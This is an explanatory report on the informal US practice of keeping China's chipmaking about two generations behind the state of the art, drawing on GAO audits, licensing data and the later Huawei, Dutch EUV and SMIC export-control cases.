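# The US "sliding scale" in chip export controls on China before 2022, and why it was abandoned

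## Chip generations, export licences and the idea of a fixed lag

On 16 September 2022 President Joe Biden's National Security Advisor, Jake Sullivan, announced that the United States would no longer aim to stay only a few steps ahead of its competitors in advanced computer chips, but would keep the largest lead it could. He called the older approach a "sliding scale". For years, US officials had used export licences to hold China's chipmaking about two generations behind the newest technology in commercial production.

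### What a chip generation is

A chip is a small piece of material, usually silicon, carrying millions or billions of transistors, the switches that do its computing. Manufacturers print these onto the silicon using a process called lithography. Printing finer features fits more transistors on a chip and makes it more powerful. Engineers used to measure feature size in microns (millionths of a metre) and now use nanometres (thousandths of a micron). Each standard reduction in size is called a generation, or node. The General Accounting Office (GAO) investigates the executive branch for Congress. Its 2002 audit, *Export Controls*, put each reduction at about 28 percent, for example from 0.35 micron to 0.25 or from 0.25 to 0.18.

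The 28 percent cut applies to both the length and the width of a transistor. Since 0.72 × 0.72 is about 0.52, a transistor of the new generation takes up roughly half the area of the old one, and nearly twice as many fit in the same space. Over two generations, about 3.7 times as many fit. That is a rough measure of the handicap in being "two generations behind", which GAO equated with a lag of three to four years.

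Officials had good reason to measure a national lead in chip generations. The industry already used feature size to describe how advanced a factory was, and engineers design chipmaking equipment to reach a given size, so officials could put the same number in a regulation or a licence. By this measure, the state of the art is the newest generation in commercial production anywhere in the world, and a country's lag is the number of generations between that and its best factory.

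It is still an imperfect measure, partly because a machine's rated size does not settle what a skilled factory can make with it. Manufacturing experts told GAO that engineers could tune equipment designed for 0.25 to 0.18 micron to produce chips at 0.18 to 0.13 micron, a full generation finer, though pushing the equipment too far spoils more chips and raises costs. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, explains that chipmakers later extended the range of their machines through multi-patterning, in which a lithography machine combines two or more images to make a single layer. Approving a machine for one generation of chips may therefore allow a factory to produce the next generation as well.

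People also disagree about what counts as the leading edge. In 2001 the industry put the state of the art at 0.13 micron, while an expert at the Naval Research Laboratory put worldwide commercial production at 0.18. A two-generation lag would set the limit at 0.25 micron by the first figure and 0.35 by the second, so the choice of figure would determine whether 0.25-micron equipment could be exported.

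Some chips hardly fit the scale. GAO applied the term "generation" only to large-scale silicon circuits, which leaves out chips made of gallium arsenide, a material once used only for military and aerospace purposes. ChinaTalk points out that flash memory, which stores data in phones, improves by stacking layers rather than shrinking them. A modern node name such as "7 nanometres" is a trade label that no longer gives the length of any particular feature on the chip. Two firms' "7 nanometre" chips can differ in density, so counting nodes gives only a rough ordering.

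### How an export licence works

Chips and the machines that make them are dual-use items, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department controls exports of these items through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). At the time of the 2002 audit, the Commerce Control List gave technical specifications for about 2,400 items. The list has one group for chipmaking equipment, including lithography systems, etching tools and testers, and another for materials such as silicon wafers and purified gases. Whether an exporter needs a licence usually depends on both the item and the destination. A machine that can go freely to one country may need a licence for China, where the main concern is national security.

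If the item needs a licence, the exporter applies to the Commerce Department. Officials from Commerce, Defense and State, and sometimes other agencies, review the application and can approve or deny it. Under the rules that GAO examined, Commerce also returned an application without action if the exporter did not answer a request for more information within 20 days. The approval rate therefore depends partly on whether one counts returned applications.

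Approval usually comes with conditions. For chipmaking equipment, these could cover the feature size of the chips the buyer may produce, the types of chip it may not produce, and which customers it may sell them to. A licence might let a Chinese factory install a machine capable of 0.18 micron on condition that it made nothing finer than 0.25 micron. Such conditions are only useful if the US can check compliance. It does this through end-use checks, in which US officials visit to see where the equipment is and what the buyer does with it. In China, these visits need Chinese cooperation because they take place under an arrangement the two governments negotiated in 1998. Since October 2022, according to RANE's *The U.S. Deals China's Semiconductor Sector With Its Biggest Blow Yet* (2022), a firm that does not complete a requested check goes onto an "Unverified List" and then has 60 days before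 BIS begins the process of moving it to a harsher list.

A rule about chip generations can enter the licensing procedure at two points. Regulators can write a feature size into the control list, which determines when an exporter must apply for a licence, or officials can apply an unwritten limit when reviewing applications, which determines whether the exporter gets one. The two-generation practice worked in the second way, since the regulations named no permitted level relative to the state of the art.

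### Items, buyers and uses

*U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, distinguishes "list-based" controls from controls on end users and end uses. List-based controls apply to specific technologies and cover every Chinese buyer, public or private. End-user controls apply to particular buyers, whatever the purpose. End-use controls apply to particular purposes, so the same firm might be allowed a machine for making phone chips but refused it for making missile components. A generational lag fits naturally with list-based controls because feature size is a property of the machine rather than of the buyer or the purpose.

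The best-known end-user control is the Entity List. BIS places on it foreign companies, institutes and individuals that it believes are involved, or could become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that exporters need a licence to send listed organisations items on the Commerce Control List, and other items too. Listing is therefore not in itself a ban. It also applies only to the names on the list, so a firm's unlisted affiliates can keep buying.

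How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends on the standard officials apply to applications. Under case-by-case review they judge each application on its facts, with no leaning either way, while under a presumption of denial they refuse unless the applicant makes a strong case. In its *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body advising Congress and the president, wanted a presumption of denial for advanced lithography machines that could make chips at the 16-nanometre node and below. It wanted the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the same presumption because the most important suppliers were there.

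US export licensing ordinarily applies to American goods, and a chip made in Taiwan by a Taiwanese company does not obviously count as one. The foreign direct product rule closes part of that gap by extending licensing to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS widened the rule to cover any firm using such inputs to produce chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The rule applies widely because American firms are strong in chip design software and manufacturing equipment. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of Cold War technology controls with current ones, notes that US restrictions on such software and equipment also affect exports to China from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

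### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States supplemented its own export law by coordinating with allies. From 1949 it worked with most of its NATO allies and Japan through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris to agree on lists of technology to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. Members promised not to export prohibited items. Exports that were restricted but not banned outright needed unanimous approval in advance, so a single government could block another's sale.

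The members dissolved CoCom in 1994. Two years later a larger group, which included Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement. It had 33 members at the time of the 2002 audit and now has 42, not including China. The Cold War controls on chipmaking equipment carried over into the new body, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* by the think tank IAPS. Wassenaar's members keep common lists of dual-use items and exchange some information about sales, but they name no target country. Each government decides for itself what to license and, unlike in CoCom, no member can veto another's exports.

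Neither CoCom nor its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, rested on a treaty, but in the change the United States lost a shared adversary and its veto over other members' exports. After 1996 a US official could refuse to license an American machine for a Chinese factory, but nothing in Wassenaar obliged the Japanese or Dutch government to refuse an equivalent one. The length of any lag maintained by US licences alone therefore depended on what other suppliers were willing to sell.

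### Three rules for a threshold

Suppose the state of the art in chips is generation 10, and the industry reaches a new generation every two years. An exporting country that wants to limit a rival's access could set the limit two generations behind the state of the art and raise it as chips advance, or it could keep the limit at generation 8.

| Year | State of the art | Moving threshold | Lag | Fixed threshold | Lag |
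|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 14 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

If S is the state-of-the-art chip generation, the moving rule permits exports of generation S − 2, so the lag stays at two generations. The fixed rule permits generation 8, so the lag is S − 8 and grows as long as the industry advances. In year 0 the two rules permit the same exports. An observer therefore cannot tell from one licensing decision which rule an official is following, and would need a series of decisions over several years or a written statement of the aim.

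A fixed lag in generations keeps the ratio between the leader's transistor density and the follower's constant, at about 3.7, but the lag in years depends on the pace of the industry. Two generations are four years in the example, but would be eight if each new generation took four years to arrive. If progress stopped altogether, there would be nothing newer to release under the moving rule, and the follower could remain two generations behind indefinitely.

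The third possibility is a total ban, which sets no permitted level, so the lag depends entirely on what the rival can build for itself, buy elsewhere or smuggle. The lag under the other two rules also depends partly on these things, because a threshold limits what one country's exporters may sell but doesn't directly limit what the rival can make. If another supplier offers generation 11 in year 4, a threshold of 10 no longer holds anyone back. A rival that buys generation 10 machines but can't run them well will be further behind than the rule intends.

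The rules also differ in how much the exporter loses. Under a moving threshold, its firms keep selling machines that are a little out of date, and the rival has less reason to develop its own. According to the Congressional Research Service, sales to China in the years before 2018 earned revenue for US firms but also helped China develop some competitive capabilities. A fixed threshold shuts the exporter out of more of the market with every generation, because customers who want to modernise soon want something above the threshold. A ban gives up the whole market at once, along with any leverage from the rival's dependence on imports.

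### Two names for one practice

"Sliding scale" is a fair description of the moving rule, but the label is Sullivan's. Earlier documents state how far behind China should be kept and only imply that the limit would move as chips advanced. In 2001 and 2002 officials and auditors spoke of keeping China "two generations behind". Tkacik (2006), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called this a rule of thumb. A March 2021 Reuters story, published in The Financial Express as *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, referred to a "longstanding regulatory practice" that the AI commission wanted to turn into formal policy. No official is known to have publicly called the rule a "sliding scale" before 2022, but this is based on only a few web searches, and licensing officers may have used the phrase among themselves.

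The versions differ in substance. GAO auditors described an aim of keeping China *at least* two generations behind the *global* state of the art. NSCAI proposed that the United States remain two generations ahead of China in designing and making advanced chips, which measures China's lag against American industry. These aims are equivalent only while American factories are among the most advanced in the world. If the best factories are in Taiwan and American ones trail them by a generation, a China two generations behind the global state of the art is only one behind the United States. Sullivan spoke of staying "only a couple of generations ahead", describing this as a limit on American ambition, whereas the officials of 2001 had described the two generations as a limit on what China could buy.

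## What audits and official records show about the two-generation practice

Most of what outsiders know about the unwritten two-generation practice comes from two audits. Senator Fred Thompson, the senior minority member of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, requested the first audit because China was quickly acquiring modern chipmaking technology. Between February 2001 and January 2002, GAO auditors spoke to more than 170 people in governments, companies and universities. They toured a chip factory in Shanghai, Motorola's plant in Tianjin and a state research institute in Beijing. They also analysed the Commerce Department's licensing records and the export reports that members file with the Wassenaar Arrangement.

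### An aim that officials described and their departments denied

In March 2001 two senior officials told the auditors that the United States used export controls to keep China's chipmaking at least two generations behind the state of the art. They were Commerce's under secretary for export administration and the head of the technology security directorate at the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Both said the practice was undocumented. The chairman of an industry advisory committee confirmed the practice, as did company officials, who complained that they could not tell why the government approved one sale and refused another.

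The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all rejected this account after seeing a draft of the audit. Commerce Secretary Donald Evans wrote in January 2002 that the government did not use licensing to keep China two generations behind. State called the idea a flawed premise, and Defense wanted the auditors to delete it. The departments pointed instead to the Export Administration Regulations, the rules for dual-use exports, which stated that for China "the general licensing policy is to approve" applications. Officials would extend the review or refuse a license if the goods would directly and substantially strengthen China's armed forces in certain fields, such as electronic warfare, anti-submarine warfare, intelligence gathering and air superiority. They had to consider each application individually, and could approve one even if the buyer was military.

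Commerce undercut its own denial in the detailed comments enclosed with Evans's letter. It acknowledged that certain exports of chipmaking equipment to China were "limited to two generations behind state-of-the-art levels" because of national security or other concerns about a particular sale. It added that it had several times approved better equipment for plants in China wholly owned by US companies. But it said no policy-level official had told the auditors of a two-generation policy. GAO replied that the under secretary was such an official and that he had confirmed his account in January 2002, after leaving office. GAO kept its finding but revised the text to distinguish the written policy from the practice.

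The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the letters suggest. The regulations required officials to weigh an item's military contribution but set no numerical threshold, and "two generations behind" would have served as a working limit, an informal practice with known exceptions rather than a settled policy. Commerce's admission is the best evidence for this practice because the department made it while arguing the opposite.

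As evidence against the practice, the State Department cited the government's decision to let Motorola equip its Tianjin plant. The auditors replied that the licences covered 0.25-micron equipment, which was two generations behind the 0.13-micron state of the art and so exactly at the limit. Their reply answers the department's objection but does not prove that the limit decided the case, because officials following only the written regulation could have approved the same equipment.

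### Whether China stayed two generations behind

GAO compared the smallest features that factories in China and the United States could make in various years. Features shrink by 28 percent per generation, according to the audit, so China's lag in generations is the logarithm of the ratio of Chinese to American feature size, divided by the logarithm of 1/0.72. The last row of the table uses figures from the second audit, in 2008.

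| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) | Ratio | Lag in generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 2008 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

China's lag behind the state of the art grew until the mid-1990s, then shrank from more than six generations to one in about seven years. It narrowed to two generations around 1999. The aim of keeping China two generations behind was already failing or about to fail when the two officials described it to the auditors. The state of the art was then 0.13 micron, so a two-generation lag would have held China to 0.25 micron, but according to the audit its most advanced plant was at 0.18.

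Defense disputed that figure. The plant belonged to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), founded in 2000. Defense cited a November 2001 press release in which the company said its production was at 0.25 micron, and a RAND Corporation study that estimated China was six to eight years behind. GAO responded that RAND had relied on data from 1997, while GAO's own figures came from SMIC's management.

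The estimate of how far China lagged depends largely on this one factory. The audit listed China's eight newest major plants, and SMIC's was the only one at 0.18 micron. Two more were at 0.25 micron, and the other five ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. If Defense was right about SMIC, China was exactly two generations behind in 2001 and the practice was still working, but only just.

It also matters whether foreign-owned factories count as China's. SMIC, Motorola and Grace, the three firms with plants at 0.25 micron or better, reported to the auditors that they had no Chinese ownership. The most advanced plants with majority Chinese ownership, two joint ventures with the Japanese company NEC, worked at 0.35 micron, three generations behind. Commerce's exception for American-owned plants suggests that licensing officials cared about this distinction. But foreign ownership did not keep the chips from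 Chinese buyers, since several of the new plants would make custom chips for any customer, which the auditors took to include the Chinese military.

### What the licence figures show

The auditors also examined the outcomes of applications to export nearly $1.6 billion worth of chipmaking equipment and materials to China in fiscal years 1997 to 2000. By number, officials approved 64.6 percent of the equipment applications and 78.3 percent of the materials applications. By value, they denied only 0.4 and 0.5 percent. The approval and denial shares don't add up to 100 percent because they use different measures and because Commerce returned many applications without a decision. In the table below, an asterisk marks shares calculated by subtracting the published shares from 100 percent.

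| Outcome | Equipment, by number | Equipment, by value | Materials, by number | Materials, by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 64.6% | 98.8%* | 78.3% | 71.7%* |
| Returned without action | 26.1% | 0.8% | 13.0% | 27.8% |
| Denied | 9.3%* | 0.4% | 8.7%* | 0.5% |

Officials refused about one equipment application in eleven, but the average refused application was worth less than a twentieth of the overall average. By value, they allowed almost all proposed equipment sales.

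The two-generation limit could have worked without producing many refusals, because exporters who knew roughly where it lay had little reason to apply for anything above it. The Defense Department also complained that the approval rates did not account for the conditions on what buyers could make.

The conditions were weak because nobody checked whether buyers met them. US officials in China had made no end-use checks on chipmaking equipment in the previous five years. An assistant secretary of commerce testified in January 2002 that the Chinese government dictated the schedule. Most of the visits it allowed were to inspect high-performance computers that no longer needed a licence, and 700 checks were waiting. The Defense Department objected that the audit contained no evidence of a Chinese buyer breaking its conditions. That was true, but it was weak evidence of compliance because no inspector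 had gone to look.

### Why the limit leaked

The Wassenaar control list and the US list both set the threshold for chipmaking equipment at 0.50 micron, which was four generations behind the state of the art in 2001. More advanced equipment needed a licence, but European, Japanese and American authorities were all approving equipment at least two generations finer than the threshold. The United States was the only Wassenaar member concerned about China's purchases of such equipment.

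American officials also could not easily see what other Wassenaar members were selling. Members shared no information about approved exports for 97 percent of the electronics items on the control list. Of the 26 entries for chipmaking equipment, they shared it for only one, which covered reactors that grow thin crystal layers from metal-organic gases. Manufacturers use these reactors to make gallium arsenide and similar chips. The arrangement had no rule against undercutting, so a member could approve a sale that another member had recently denied.

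In May 1998, for example, Commerce refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell one of these reactors to the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute, fearing that the institute would divert it to military use. Aixtron, a German company, sold the institute equivalent equipment. The US government protested formally to the German government, but Emcore had already lost a sale worth millions of dollars and the institute had its reactor. Members did report their exports of this one type of chipmaking equipment, so better reporting alone would probably not have stopped the sale. But as Defense pointed out, chips of this kind fall outside the scale of generations, so the case is weak evidence about the two-generation limit itself.

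In 2001 SMIC ordered a machine from the Californian company ETEC to make masks, the stencils that lithography machines project onto silicon, for 0.35-micron products. It cancelled the order because the US licence took too long, and bought from Micronic in Sweden instead. Commerce later let ETEC sell SMIC a better model, for 0.25-micron products. Both machines were within a two-generation limit, so ETEC lost a sale to the delay even though the practice was not meant to keep either machine from China.

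The State Department responded that without US or Wassenaar controls, China would have obtained better equipment sooner and with fewer restrictions, and said this was almost self-evident. GAO declined to speculate. State is probably right that the controls slowed China's access to better equipment, because licensing delayed purchases and some sales did not happen, but its argument does not indicate by how much. The audit's figures show that the controls did not preserve a two-generation lag. They can't show what the lag would have been without controls, because there is no comparison case in which China bought freely.

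The Commerce and Defense departments could have reduced this uncertainty. Commerce had completed no study since 1987 of which chipmaking equipment was available from foreign suppliers, and neither department had studied the cumulative effect of exports on US security. GAO recommended that the departments make these assessments, set out their policy in writing and explain it to Congress and industry. In 2006 Commerce reported that it had started no such assessments and that industry had not asked for any, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

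### A written threshold that moved for another reason

Export controls on computers did have a written limit. In January 2002, when the departments were denying the two-generation policy, President George W. Bush raised the speed above which exporting a computer to China, India or Russia required a licence. The limit went from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). This was the seventh revision since 1993, and together the revisions had raised the limit nearly a thousandfold.

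The government justified the new limit by the computers' availability, though on a chart the change would look like a sliding scale. In its report to Congress, the government predicted that ten named companies would be widely selling computers near the new limit by early 2002. If buyers could get the machines anyway, controls would only hurt American sellers. GAO checked with the companies and found that by May only one of them, Unisys, was making such a computer. Commerce had not formally studied foreign supply because, officials said, industry had presented its case informally. Industry representatives had also told Defense officials that China was the important long-term market and that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit stayed where it was. The law also required an analysis of the computers' military uses and their effect on national security, but the auditors found little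 on either.

Rising limits on chipmaking equipment would not by themselves prove that officials were trying to keep China a constant two generations behind. Officials may have been dropping controls they could no longer make work because foreign companies sold similar equipment. Either policy can raise the limits at the same pace, but the two differ when a foreign company starts selling something new. Officials guided by foreign availability would then lift the control even if that eliminated the American lead, while officials trying to preserve the two-generation lag would keep it and try to persuade the foreign government to restrict sales too.

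### The 2008 audit and the turn to trusted buyers

The House Committee on Foreign Affairs asked for an update, and in September 2008 GAO reported that China's best factory was about one generation, or one to two years, behind the state of the art. SMIC was making 65-nanometre chips while American companies were making 45-nanometre ones. The gap was about the same as at the first audit six years earlier.

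Most Chinese production used far older technology. The industry association SEMI estimated that in 2006, 82 percent of China's capacity was for chips between 500 and 180 nanometres, four to seven generations behind. Only about 7 percent was within one generation of the state of the art. On this evidence, if the practice was meant to keep every factory in China at least two generations behind, it had failed, but most of the industry was still much further behind than that. It is again unclear how much the controls contributed, because much of the demand in China was for older chips. In the first audit, 87 percent of demand was for sizes of 0.6 micron and above.

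Neither measure is much help in assessing weapons. The processor in the F-22, then the newest American fighter aircraft, had 0.8-micron features, and in 2002 GAO judged it at least four generations behind what factories in China could make. Military designers tend to use older chips because weapons take so long to develop. China could therefore be two generations behind in commercial production and still have ample access to the kind of chips that the regulations were supposed to keep from its military. However, defence experts told the auditors that China still had trouble turning components into working weapons.

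In 2006, about 97 percent of Chinese factories' spending on chipmaking equipment still went to foreign suppliers, and China had no domestic source of lithography machines. The United States no longer had a domestic source of the most advanced ones either, because a Dutch company had bought Silicon Valley Group, the last competitive American manufacturer, in 2001. US export controls on lithography machines, which do most to determine a factory's generation, now relied on the decisions of the Dutch and Japanese governments.

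The 2008 audit does not mention the two-generation aim. It lists the factors officials considered when judging licence applications as the type and quantity of the item, the buyer, the intended use and foreign availability, but not distance from the state of the art. In December 2007 IBM licensed its 45-nanometre manufacturing technology to SMIC for making phone chips and similar products. This seems inconsistent with a two-generation limit, because American companies were then producing chips of that same generation. Officials may have treated the deal as an exception, or the practice may have weakened by then.

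Commerce was meanwhile shifting its attention from the machine to whether the US government trusted the buyer. In June 2007 it introduced the Validated End-User programme, which let companies in China that passed a screening receive approved items without individual licences. Three of the first five companies could receive chipmaking equipment or materials: SMIC, Hua Hong NEC and the Chinese subsidiary of Applied Materials, an American equipment maker. Screened companies had to use the items only for civilian purposes, keep records and accept visits from US officials. Commerce could still restrict the kinds of chips these companies made, so a limit on generations remained possible.

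The US Commerce Department could not easily check how Chinese companies used equipment they imported under its Validated End-User programme. It launched the programme without an agreement with China on inspection visits, and in October 2007 the Chinese commerce ministry barred companies from hosting foreign export-control investigators without its permission. Commerce also had no final procedures for choosing which companies to visit or for conducting the visits. The Government Accountability Office recommended suspending the programme until Commerce had both an agreement and procedures. Commerce disagreed, arguing that a 2004 inspection agreement was enough. The programme was still small, covering about 6 percent of chipmaking equipment exports to China in its first nine months.

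Between 2002 and 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 ordinary licences for exports of chipmaking equipment and materials to China, 903 of which required an inspection after delivery. Commerce would not let the auditors publish the number of inspections that took place, but the auditors described it as limited.

### A proposal to make the objective explicit

In March 2021 NSCAI's *Final Report* called for the United States to adopt a national objective of staying at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in microelectronics. Three departments had told auditors in 2002 that roughly the same goal was not their policy. A public objective would have addressed one of the auditors' complaints, that exporters could not tell which rule applied to them.

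The 2001 regulations focused on whether an item would contribute directly to particular military capabilities. In *Technology Protection*, its chapter on export controls, NSCAI wanted the government to use the controls to slow competitors' development of their own industries as well. The commission still regarded domestic innovation as the main part of any strategy for keeping the US lead.

The commission's proposed limit on lithography machines was stricter than its objective required. The newest chips in commercial production in early 2021 were at 5 nanometres, so two generations behind was 10 nanometres, with 7 in between. The commission wanted a presumption of denial starting at 16 nanometres, which would have held China to even older chips, and the lag would have grown unless officials moved that threshold. It was thus proposing a two-generation lead as the minimum, with a control that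 could produce a much larger one. Eighteen months later, Sullivan announced that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough.

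## What the Huawei, Dutch EUV and SMIC cases show

The best evidence about the two-generation practice in the years after the 2008 audit is how officials treated particular companies and machines. In 2019 the first Trump administration restricted American sales to Huawei and pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale of one lithography machine, and in 2020 it restricted sales to SMIC. These cases cannot show that officials had a single intention in all three decisions. Officials gave a different reason for each: sanctions violations for Huawei, the machine's security risks for the Dutch sale, and links to the Chinese military for SMIC.

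### Huawei: a company ban with a line inside it

On 16 May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List. Suppliers now needed a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and applications faced a presumption of denial. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (BIS, 2019) gave as its main example of Huawei's conduct a 13-count indictment accusing the company of violating sanctions on Iran, among other offences. The notice drew no distinction between old and new chips. On paper the listing was close to a total ban on one buyer, rather than a limit designed to keep China's chip technology behind.

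Much of what Huawei bought fell outside the listing, because US rules applied to few goods made abroad. They covered a foreign-made item only if it contained a certain share of controlled American content or met the narrow tests of the existing foreign direct product rule (Federal Register, 2020). A phone chip from a Taiwanese factory usually met neither condition, even if it was made with American software and machines.

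BIS restricted these chips in two steps. From 15 May 2020, it required a licence for a foreign-made chip if Huawei had designed it and the factory's essential equipment derived from specified US technology or software. Chips already in production could still ship until 14 September. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so on 17 August BIS dropped the design condition. It now required a licence for any chip from such a factory if Huawei was a party to the sale, or if the chip would go into something Huawei made or ordered.

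The August notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), also records a rare public exchange about a generational cut-off. An industry association had asked BIS to exempt technology "several generations behind" the state of the art, such as analogue chips at 28, 65 and 130 nanometres. BIS refused, replying that the government had considered a technology threshold before issuing the May rule and had decided that it needed to review every transaction. This is evidence against a written generational rule for Huawei, but not against an unwritten one, because the association wanted to change which sales needed a licence, while the two-generation practice had affected which applications were approved.

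At that second stage, BIS promised in the August rule to review case by case any foreign-made items that could support telecommunications equipment only below the 5G level, such as 4G and 3G. It kept the presumption of denial for everything else. A supplier could therefore hope to sell Huawei a chip for a 4G phone but not for a 5G one. In effect, the rule applied a relative lead within a company ban by holding Huawei one generation of mobile networks behind.

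This rule still differed from the sliding scale in two ways. It distinguished between products, even though the same factory process can make chips for both 4G and 5G phones. BIS also fixed the threshold at "5G" rather than "the newest network standard", so the arrival of 6G would not by itself allow 5G chips to be sold.

The restrictions pushed Huawei towards Chinese suppliers. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, chip self-sufficiency was a top national security priority for China after 2018, with more than $100 billion in government support. In September 2026 Huawei said that its newest phone chip contained no US-made components (Amir 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). This is the company's own claim, and it does not cover the machines that made the chip.

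### The EUV licence: a ceiling on progress

The second case concerned EUV lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplied. They print circuits using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the previous type, DUV immersion, uses 193-nanometre light passing through a layer of water. The shorter wavelength prints finer features in a single exposure.

Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* gives a more exact sequence of events than later accounts, which reduce the events to a Dutch "ban" in 2019. The article drew on people familiar with the effort and on a public Dutch licence database.

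| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The Dutch government licenses ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer |
| Late 2018 and January 2019 | US and Dutch officials meet at the Dutch embassy in Washington |
| June 2019 | Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urges Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale |
| 30 June 2019 | The licence expires unused |
| 18 July 2019 | US officials raise the sale during Rutte's White House visit, and he receives an intelligence report on it |
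| Following weeks | The usual eight-week period for a renewal ends without a new licence |

ASML never named the customer, but Nikkei and others identified it as SMIC. The White House meeting cannot have cancelled the licence, which had lapsed 18 days earlier, but it may have influenced the renewal. Reuters inferred from the timing that the pressure "appears to have worked", since the Dutch government would not discuss the case. ASML said at the time that it was still waiting for an answer to a new application. The $150 million machine stayed in the Netherlands, although the Dutch government had announced no ban.

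American officials relied on persuasion because they had no legal tool to block the export. The United States could require a licence for many high-tech goods going to China from other countries if American components made up more than 25 percent of their value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and found that it did not meet that threshold, according to one of Reuters' sources. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the decision whether to allow the export belonged to the Dutch.

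Refusing to sell a country EUV machines works like a fixed threshold, because one type of machine serves several generations of chips. Leading factories have used EUV for 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, while a country without it is limited to what DUV machines can make. If that limit is 7 nanometres, the country was one generation behind when the leaders were at 5 nanometres in 2020, two when they reached 3 in 2022, and three when they reached 2 in late 2025. Under a moving threshold set two generations behind the leaders, officials would have released machines for 5-nanometre production by then.

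By the same count, the EUV decision is weak evidence of which rule officials had in mind in 2019. Until the leading chipmakers reached 2 nanometres in late 2025, a two-generation limit would have kept China to chips of 7 nanometres or larger, which factories can make without EUV. Officials who wanted a constant lag would therefore have opposed the sale, as would those who wanted the largest possible lead. Their advice would have differed only from late 2025, three years after Sullivan announced the change of policy.

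### SMIC: the 10-nanometre line

Early in 2020 the Commerce Department told some suppliers that they did not need "military end user" licences to sell to SMIC. But in September it wrote to suppliers that equipment sent to the company posed an "unacceptable risk" of military use, and required individual licences for certain items (The Japan Times, 2020).

On 18 December BIS put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List, citing military-civil fusion and evidence of SMIC's dealings with the Chinese military industry. In a Commerce Department press release, Secretary Wilbur Ross added the broader aim of keeping China from using American technology to reach "indigenous advanced technology levels" in support of its military.

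The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave SMIC milder terms than most of the other entities it listed at the same time. Under its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), 60 of the 77 newly listed entities faced a presumption of denial for all items. For SMIC and its affiliates, the presumption covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, including EUV technology. BIS would review applications for other items case by case.

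Of the three cases, SMIC's comes closest to the old practice. The state of the art in December 2020 was 5 nanometres, followed by 7 and then 10, so the 10-nanometre generation was two behind. But the presumption of denial included 10 nanometres, so the most advanced generation left to case-by-case review was 14 nanometres, three behind. If officials were applying the two-generation practice, they did so one generation more strictly than the audits had described.

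The line was also a fixed number. If it had been the first position of a moving threshold, officials should have relaxed it to allow 10-nanometre equipment once the leading chipmakers reached 3 nanometres in 2022. Instead, the October 2022 rules tightened it to 16 or 14 nanometres for processors and similar chips. We can't infer from this what the officials who set the line expected in 2020, because a different administration had changed the goal by October 2022.

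The words "uniquely required", which BIS did not define, weakened the restriction from the start. The law firm Orrick's *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021) illustrates the problem with a car that can travel at 300 miles per hour. The car needs a powerful engine to reach that speed, but the engine is "uniquely" required only if it can run at no other speed. Most chipmaking equipment is not limited in this way, since a tool that etches 7-nanometre chips can usually etch 28-nanometre ones too. On Orrick's reading, such a tool escaped the presumption of denial.

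BIS did not clear this up. One senior official told industry that tools usable both above and below 10 nanometres would get case-by-case review, but later said that "uniquely required" did include tools usable at larger sizes. Exporters took the more permissive reading. According to Verdict, one person told the Wall Street Journal that the restriction "effectively became language that has no meaning". When other officials later proposed closing the gap, people in the Commerce Department opposed them, according to a report summarised by the IET. The clearest example of a tool needed only for advanced chips was an EUV machine, which SMIC already could not get from the Netherlands.

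Licensing data that Congress released in October 2021 show that the Huawei and SMIC listings restricted exports only lightly in practice. The figures cover 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021 and come from Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021) and a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald.

| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Licences approved | 113 | 188 |
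| Approximate share of applications approved | 70% | 90% |
| Value authorised | more than $61 billion | more than $41 billion |
| Licences for non-sensitive goods | 80 | 121 |

The non-sensitive goods needed a licence only because the buyer was on the list. The remaining 33 licences for Huawei and 67 for SMIC covered more sensitive items. The dollar values overstate the trade because exporters use only about half of all licences. The Commerce Department also called the period an "arbitrary snapshot". Still, the approval rates are hard to reconcile with a near-total ban on Huawei.

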